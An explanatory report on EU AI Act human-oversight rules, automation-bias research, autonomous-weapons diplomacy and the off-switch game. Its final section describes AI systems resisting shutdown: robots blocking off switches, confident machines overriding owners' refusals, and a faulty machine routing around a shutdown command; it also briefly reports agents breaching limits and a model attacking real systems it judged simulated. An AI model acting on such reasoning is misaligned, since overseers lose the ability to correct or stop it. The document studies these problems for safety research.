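The Act defines high risk mainly by what a system is for, not by how advanced it is, so a chatbot that suggests recipes is not high-risk even if its model is very capable. One group of high-risk systems serves purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* names biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control among them. The annex also covers public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. The other group is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.

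Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to the Annex III purposes from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists both dates. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

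Systems already on the market by then are exempt until somebody changes their design significantly. For systems that public authorities use, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that installs a program in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text of the rule. The *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, is responsible for most of the work. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the *deployer*.

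Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires safeguards that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check by a senior colleague. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that some systems should have built-in limits that they cannot override. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed that such limits are hard to guarantee.

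Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of any explanatory tools;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
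- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The safe state matters because stopping a system can itself do harm. If staff halt a program that sorts emergency calls, the calls must still reach somebody.

Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The check does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are obvious users of such software, so the exception could remove the check in many of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

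Nothing in Article 14 says how many of a system's errors an overseer should catch, or how much time each case should get.

### A system that ranks benefit claims for fraud

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a program that flags benefit claims for a case handler to investigate. The Commission classes it as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. According to datenrecht.ch, a site on data law, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement does not change a system's class, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A benefits agency therefore cannot avoid the rule by having an official make the decision. A program that only translated the claims would be exempt.

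The provider must work out what the official needs to check a score, and build it into the program where technically feasible. For example, the program could note that the employer on the form does not match the tax record, which the official can check, instead of showing only a score of 87 out of 100. The provider must also explain the program's known weaknesses, such as often flagging people who have recently moved house. The official needs a way to set a score aside, and somebody must be able to halt the ranking, presumably without halting payments.

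The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's duties. The agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure any data it feeds into the program are relevant and representative, keep the program's logs for at least six months, and tell claimants that it is using the program on them. If it has reason to think the program puts people at risk, it must suspend its use of the program and inform the provider and the national supervisory authority. As a public body, it may not use the program unless the program is in an EU register. The law firm Taylor Wessing noted in 2024 that public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and that this assessment must cover human oversight.

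Articles 14 and 26 require the provider and the agency to make it possible for the official to do the job, but they place no duty directly on the official. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for placing little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities, and the final text did not change that. In practice, the official has to open each flagged claim, compare the reason for the flag with the file, and decide based on the evidence. An official with 60 flagged claims in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each.

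### How often people catch the errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when the official refuses an honest claim because its score is high. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the official lets a fraudulent claim through because its score is low.

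Researchers have observed for decades that people rely too much on automated recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

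AI agents make checking harder because they deliver finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it contained a fault that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two the code was also faulty but passed the check, so participants could find the fault only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. The researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functions.

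Participants readily noticed the faults that made the check fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An agency would therefore learn little by asking its overseers whether they were checking properly.

The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had dealt with the hidden fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. This does not prove that more time would have helped, since repairing a fault also takes time. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often used AI agents did no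 better than those who seldom used them.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by European Commission researchers, examined whether overseers prevent discrimination. First, 528 people played the part of applicants for jobs or loans, adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much borrowed money to repay. Then 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if their choices turned out well.

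Some of the professionals worked alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned the users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI did not, and those advised by the discriminatory AI discriminated against women and also shifted their choices against Italians. But the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result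 *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

This experiment shows that the two tendencies need not cancel out. People resisted much of the AI's advice and still absorbed its prejudice, and they overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices also came to reflect the bias in the suggestions.

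A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, the kind of work Article 14 covers. However, this is a demanding comparison, and a pair that falls short of it on average can still prevent a few severe errors that the AI would have made alone.

### How automation wears down its supervisor

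Automation takes away much of the practice that would help overseers improve. It handles the routine cases on which people learn the job and leaves them the cases it cannot handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this loss of practice an irony of automation in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so that the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

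An official who has investigated benefit claims by hand for ten years knows what an honest mistake on a form looks like, but a colleague who joined after the agency bought the program has mostly seen claims that the program flagged, with its reason beside each one. The agency may not notice the difference until the experienced official retires.

Attention fades much faster than skill. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode. According to The Parliament Magazine, its operator had become complacent, and the car alerted them only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Alertness also seemed to wear off quickly in the coding experiment. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These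 numbers are small, but if the effect is real, the supervisor of a system that is nearly always right gets very few reminders to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This includes the unchecked approvals that Narayanan and Kapoor warned of, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They make this argument in a position paper, and some of the evidence it cites on language models is preliminary, but the older research on automation supports the general point.

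### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in a 2022 paper on government algorithms that if people cannot reliably catch a program's errors, a rule that puts a person in charge of it makes the program look safer than it is. An agency can then adopt software that it could not have defended on its merits, because an official has the last word. When a decision is wrong, the official takes the blame, although other people built the program, bought it and set the workload.

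The official with eight minutes for each claim is in this position. If an honest claimant loses her benefit, the log will show who confirmed the flag, but it may not show that the official had 59 other claims to deal with that day. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also warns that badly designed oversight leaves people with "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

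The AI Act is less open to this criticism than a law that required only a signature. The provider and the agency have their own duties, and under Article 14, oversight is a defence against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. The Commission also refuses to treat a system as less risky because a person makes the final decision. But Article 14 does not settle who should answer for an error that an official could have corrected but missed, and an agency under pressure has every reason to blame the official.

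Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system, rather than simply remove the person. His position is close to that of defenders of human oversight, who reply that it can work if organisations test it, staff it properly and give people enough time.

### What overseers need

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They group the conditions for this under people, technology and organisation. Overseers need knowledge, skill and motivation. The system needs to be reliable, and its displays and warnings must help people see what is going wrong. The organisation has to make clear who is responsible for what, and provide resources and enough time for overseers to use their training.

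Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, start from "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. It requires that people understand a system, can intervene in it, and can trace responsibility for what it does. They also insist that a person's decision must determine the outcome. If the agency's software restored a flag after the official cleared the claim, the official would have only nominal control.

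Some remedies change the order in which people see information. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to make up their own minds before seeing it. The official could read a claim and record a view before the score appears. By the same reasoning, the two-person check for biometric matches should work better if neither person knows the other's conclusion.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. They can increase over-reliance, and they help mainly when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. The note about the employer and the tax record makes the answer easy to check because the official can look up both, but a list of 40 weighted factors probably would not.

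Mitchell and colleagues recommend protecting skill and attention by rotating staff, teaching them to recognise fatigue and preserving their expertise in the work itself. The benefits agency could preserve that expertise by having officials investigate some claims without the program. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important moments.

Overseers also need to find out when they were wrong. The professionals in the Commission's study asked for feedback and for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and afterwards the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent.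 Practice may explain part of that rise.

The agency could test its oversight much as Dissanayake and colleagues tested their participants, by slipping claims whose correct outcome it already knows into the officials' lists and counting how many false flags the officials overturn. It should also have them investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims. If the program flags 500 claims out of 10,000, officials who look only at those 500 will never discover what it missed among the other 9,500.

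Some faults, such as a program flagging foreign claimants twice as often as citizens with similar records, can't be detected from a single file. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. One person checks individual cases as they arrive, others look for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned, and compliance staff enforce the legal duties.

Before the Act passed, a piece in The Parliament Magazine called for it to require tests of human oversight. Article 14 does not explicitly require an agency to measure how many errors its overseers catch. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and it could use them to ask for such measurements. An agency that doesn't measure this could meet every requirement for training and stop buttons and still not know whether its officials notice errors.

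The main objection is cost, because agencies buy such programs largely to save staff time, and careful oversight uses up some of that time. An agency should not use a program if checking its flags properly costs more than the program saves, and it is better to find this out in a trial than after claims have been wrongly refused.

All these measures suit a program that gives a person one result at a time. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before it produces a result, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers it impossible for a person to approve each one. Liu and Xu would sort tasks by risk, so that AI handles routine tasks alone, works under supervision on moderate-risk ones, and only assists a person with the most dangerous. This saves the overseer's attention for the decisions that need it, but it makes correct sorting critical. If deleting old files is classed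 as routine, for example, an agent can do serious damage by deleting the only copy of a file without asking.

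## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use only for military purposes, so the human oversight requirement in Article 14 does not cover the machines whose mistakes are most likely to kill. Governments have been discussing separate rules for weapons for more than a decade. Most accept that people must stay responsible for the use of force, but they disagree on whether somebody must still be able to stop an attack once the weapon is on its way.

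### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision after someone activates it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that such a weapon works from a *target profile*, a general description such as the shape, heat or radar echo of a type of vehicle. The weapon attacks when its sensors detect a match. It does not need AI to meet the definition; a landmine, for example, is an autonomous weapon whose target profile is a footstep.

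Armed forces have used autonomous defensive weapons for years. Warships carry radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and some tanks have launchers that do the same at close range. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons other than mines have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Most are used only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep them out.

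Other drones guide themselves only in the last stretch of flight. The pilot selects a tank on the video feed and the software locks on to it, so the drone can still reach the tank if jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC does not count these drones as autonomous weapons, because a person chooses the target.

The dispute is over weapons that search for targets themselves. Some *loitering munitions*, drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target, can do this. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a United Nations panel's report on the war in Libya, which described weapons with "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability" that needed no data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the weapons had killed anyone while operating this way. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists'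 claims that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but not yet on a wide scale.

A drone that can follow a chosen tank and a drone that can find one may differ only in their software.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American air-defence system Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer, and fires missiles at those it treats as threats. The crew can approve each shot or supervise while the system fires automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one in each mode, killing three airmen.

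On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed it was heading towards them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British inquiry found many causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic that other units could. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting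 could have killed them if the object had been a missile.

After this accident, batteries kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that on 2 April a crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile on its screen and received an order to ready the launchers. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The missile on the screen did not exist, and the interceptors destroyed an American Hornet fighter, killing its pilot.

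The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that real targets had been rare. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would still raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. Its accuracy across all aircraft would therefore be a poor guide for a crew deciding whether to trust a warning.

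In the Tornado case, the human in the loop could refuse to fire but lacked the information and time to make that decision well. An approval button would have changed little. Tighter criteria, a working link to other radars and training in false alarms would have given the crew a better chance. In the Hornet case, the crew needed to understand that readying the launchers amounted to permission to fire.

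### Why armed forces want autonomy

Speed is the oldest reason for automating weapons. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and comes into view 28 kilometres away arrives in 40 seconds. If 20 such missiles come at once and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each, they will have judged only four when the first ones hit. Often the only workable defence against such an attack is an automatic one.

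Jamming is a more recent reason to make weapons autonomous, and it applies to attack as well as defence. A remotely piloted drone is useless if the enemy can block its radio link, but a drone that finds its own target doesn't need one. Autonomous machines can also scout roads where soldiers would otherwise be killed, and one person can launch dozens of self-guiding drones, whereas each piloted drone needs its own pilot.

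Some supporters also expect fewer wrongful deaths. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine could follow the laws of war better than a soldier, because it feels no fear or anger and can let the enemy shoot first. That is plausible for a narrow task such as recognising a warship at sea. However, the ICRC notes that these systems are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy will try to defeat them through hacking, deception and disguise. Good results on a test range are therefore weak evidence of how a weapon will perform against an opponent who has studied it. Armed forces seldom publish the combat error rates needed to settle the question.

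### Escalation, blame and the race

Critics fear that two sides' autonomous weapons could start or widen a war before anyone had decided to fight. If one country's patrol drone misread a turn as an attack and fired, the other country's drones might fire back within seconds. The trading programs of 2010 reacted to one another in much the same way, but the exchange could pause them all, and no authority can do that to two armies. The Patriot crews' strikes on their own side led to inquiries, but the same mistake against a rival's aircraft in a tense week could have led to retaliation.

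The ICRC maintains that a human always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and that commanders remain answerable for judging whether an attack is lawful. Defenders of autonomy can fairly say that the law already treats artillery this way. But an artillery officer knows where the shell should land, while the user of an autonomous weapon "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck" (ICRC, 2026). War-crimes law mostly punishes people who intended harm or knowingly risked it. A commander who followed the manual may have done neither, in which case there may be nobody to prosecute for a civilian's death.

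The third fear is of an arms race that no country can leave on its own. If weapons that wait for human approval lose to weapons that do not, each side has a reason to remove the human from the decision. Compliance with a treaty would be difficult to verify, because inspectors can count drones but cannot tell from the outside whether a drone has the software to search for targets.

Armed forces have their own reasons to keep some human control over weapons, since a weapon that hits its own side is a liability. The supervised, mostly defensive systems in use today are evidence of this restraint. But the ICRC sees the restraint weakening as armies develop swarms and offensive loitering munitions and widen the range of targets.

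### What three standards would allow

Suppose an army expects enemy tanks to cross a river valley at night. A farm road runs through the valley, and jamming has cut the army's radio links. A commander could launch 20 drones to circle over an area ten kilometres square for up to an hour and attack anything with the shape and heat of a tank.

The best-known demand is for *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Governments have never agreed on what it means. *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, describes a demanding version in which people must have control while the weapon is in use, and earlier decisions are no substitute. The user must understand both the weapon and its surroundings, and the weapon may have to work at human speed. Under this version, a commander could not launch drones that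 nobody could follow or call back, but could use drones that lock on to a tank an operator has picked. A looser reading would also allow drones to search for a few minutes over a ford where a scout had just seen tanks. Because the phrase allows both readings, it is useful for building a coalition but too ambiguous to work well as a rule.

The United States uses a different formula. A Pentagon directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement before launch, and nobody has to approve each target. The commander could therefore send the drones if senior officials had approved this type of weapon, tests had shown that it worked in such conditions, and the attack was lawful. The commander would need to consider the farm road, but it would not by itself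 rule out the launch. The word "appropriate" lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a searching drone, but it also leaves the armed forces to decide how much human judgement each weapon requires.

The third standard, proposed by the ICRC, would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and would strictly limit the rest. The limits would cover the kind of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians, and would require supervision by someone who can intervene. Tanks would be an acceptable target, but the road and the missing radio link would rule out the launch. If the commander switched the profile to soldiers on foot, the weapon would be banned even in an empty desert. One reason is that it is unlawful to attack a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, and a heat profile does not reliably show either.

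This standard gives the clearest answers of the three, but it forbids the searching drone in jammed conditions, where armies most want it. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) reached in Geneva in December 2025, is more permissive on that point. Under the draft, states should make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A one-hour timer could satisfy this without a radio link. The draft would also have states restrict such weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter, and it prohibits their use where the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires.

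Whether the commander can anticipate the effects depends partly on the traffic in the valley. Suppose the software mistakes one tractor in 200 for a tank. If ten tractors use the road during the hour, the commander should expect one wrongful attack in about 20 such launches. During the harvest, with 100 tractors on the road, the commander should expect one in every two launches. The drones and their test results are the same in both cases, so someone has to know how many tractors to expect at that time of year.

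### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The convention's expert group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations meeting transcript.

The report was weaker than many members wanted. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch for China's Xinhua news agency on the same investigation, adds that the two countries also removed requirements that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users consider ethics.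 It also reports that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

Even the wording that survived is open to dispute. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

In November the members met to decide what to do next. At the start of the week, a clear majority favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut during the final night. At about two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both expressions, and they were removed by half past three. The members agreed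 instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, and left open whether it would be binding.

Løvold, whose publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, regards the result as a veto for Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows but can regulate. The two-part approach is thus still under consideration, although the members have not promised to adopt it.

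Russia and the United States maintain that existing law is enough. That law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, whatever the technology. But it does not specify how long a drone may search, how large an area it may cover or who must be watching, which are the details that matter in the example of the valley.

Pope Leo XIV rejected leaving lethal decisions to machines in his 2026 encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. ABC News lists him among those who want action before AI weapons become too common to regulate. Løvold concludes that willing states must now look outside the convention. Countries agreed on a treaty on anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, but neither Russia nor the United States joined it.

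### The Pentagon's new command and its dispute with Anthropic

American policy is changing faster than the talks. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. 谭 reported that the government had not published a new version by late September. The 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some that American diplomats had just helped to remove in Geneva, so the revision will show whether the United States still accepts such provisions in its own policy.

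On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating. A new command of this rank needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. Many of those could have human pilots, so the plan does not commit the Pentagon to weapons that choose their own targets. But the command's success will depend on fielding more drones than pilots may be able to handle.

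The Pentagon and Anthropic had already clashed over who sets the limits on military use of AI. Early in 2026 the department demanded that the company allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. The Pentagon said that it had no plans for either use but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the armed forces might carry out.

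In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

Both sides had a reasonable point. Elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. But a model's developer is well placed to know how it fails. Anthropic's later finding that its own models explained away evidence that their targets were real supports Amodei's caution. A supplier's refusal is still a weak safeguard, because the customer can switch to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Trump's order.

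Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use. Nguyen and Horowitz connect this rule with the Anthropic case in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also places accountability for military AI within the chain of command instead of with outside regulators, so an officer who doubts that a weapon is ready would have to persuade the organisation that ordered it.

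## The off-switch game: a machine with reason to let itself be stopped

Rules that require a stop button, like Article 14, are useful only if the machine stops when somebody presses it. A kill switch works on trading programs partly because they do nothing to bypass it. But a system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system more capable than a trading program might therefore try to bypass its switch.

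A robot can have reason to block its off switch even if it has no instinct for survival. Suppose its only goal is to deliver coffee, and it ranks its plans by how likely each is to succeed. A plan that begins with blocking the off switch will rank above the same plan with the switch left working, because somebody might press it. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues, who described the problem in 2015, also wanted such a system to avoid deceiving its programmers, repair its safety measures if they broke, and remain correctable as it changed.

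Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the usual argument covers only one goal at a time. A robot meant both to fetch coffee and to respect its owner's wishes may do better overall by stopping when the owner asks. Whether a system resists shutdown therefore depends on everything it values. The off-switch game is an attempt to work out what a machine would have to value and believe for stopping to be its best choice.

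### Why waiting can be the best move

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is. The machine is considering a single action. It can act at once and give the person no chance to intervene, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

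Suppose a household assistant program has found a buyer for its owner's old bicycle. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner would be glad of the sale, which would make it worth +10 to them, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner is attached to the bicycle, which would make the sale worth −20. The program compares its options by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

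- Selling at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner will allow a sale they want and stop one they do not.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the action's value to the person is *U*, acting yields the average of *U* and switching off yields zero. If the person judges correctly, waiting yields *U* when *U* is positive and zero when it is negative. That result is never lower than *U* or zero, so its average is at least as high as that of either alternative. If the machine thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, waiting is strictly better than both.

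A machine that is 95 per cent sure the owner wants the sale still does better by asking first. Selling at once yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, while asking yields 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

The result depends on the machine treating the person's decision as evidence. If it believed the off switch was triggered at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Soares and colleagues had tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the machine has a positive reason to keep the switch working, because the person has information it lacks.

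### How confidence erodes deference

The machine has to allow for the owner's mistakes. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the sale is good or bad. For the machine that is 95 per cent sure, waiting now yields 9.5 × (1 − *e*) − 1 × *e*, or 9.5 − 10.5*e*, while selling at once still yields 8.5. The machine therefore waits only if the owner is wrong less than about 9.5 per cent of the time.

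| Machine's confidence that the sale is good | Value of selling at once | Value of waiting | Machine waits if the owner's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

In the first row, the alternative to waiting is switching off, because selling would lose value on average. An owner who is wrong 5 per cent of the time can stop the machine when it is 95 per cent sure, but not when it is 99 per cent sure, even though the owner's judgement is equally good in both cases.

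Sometimes the machine would be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. But the machine decides whether to defer based on its own confidence, which may be misplaced. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real systems after it wrongly concluded that they were simulated.

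The obvious remedy is to build machines that are less sure of themselves, but this also makes them less useful. A program with no idea what its owner likes cannot tell which proposals are worth making, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. They advise designers to match the machine's uncertainty to what it knows. They also assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to other patterns of error.

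Even a very low rate of error in a user's answers can remove a machine's reason to ask before acting. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to its user is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. That small advantage disappears if the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Users could easily exceed that rate, because people mishear questions, deceive themselves about what they want and sometimes lie.

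Such a machine might still listen to the user, but it would book the hotel whatever the answer, because it would treat a refusal as a mistake. In a more serious version of the example, the machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and it carries out the plan without asking.

### A machine with the wrong starting beliefs

The machine's confidence comes from its *prior*, its starting beliefs about people's wishes, and from how it interprets what it sees later. The game was attractive because designers would not have to write down exactly what people value. Neth points out that they would have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

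*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could make a machine ignore a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the mathematical framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that a mistake has reversed a sign in the machine's goal, so that it counts a certain harm as a benefit. In half of those cases the machine's action does that harm, causing a loss of 50 points. The average loss is therefore 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the person can gain at most. A shutdown command does not prevent this loss, because the faulty machine calculates that carrying on is better whatever the person says.

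Carey then changed the machine so that it had to obey the command regardless of its calculations. The person could now gain 0.9 on average. But when the example included a route around the point where the command took effect, the faulty machine took it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, carefully checked piece of software rather than on all of a machine's beliefs being correct.

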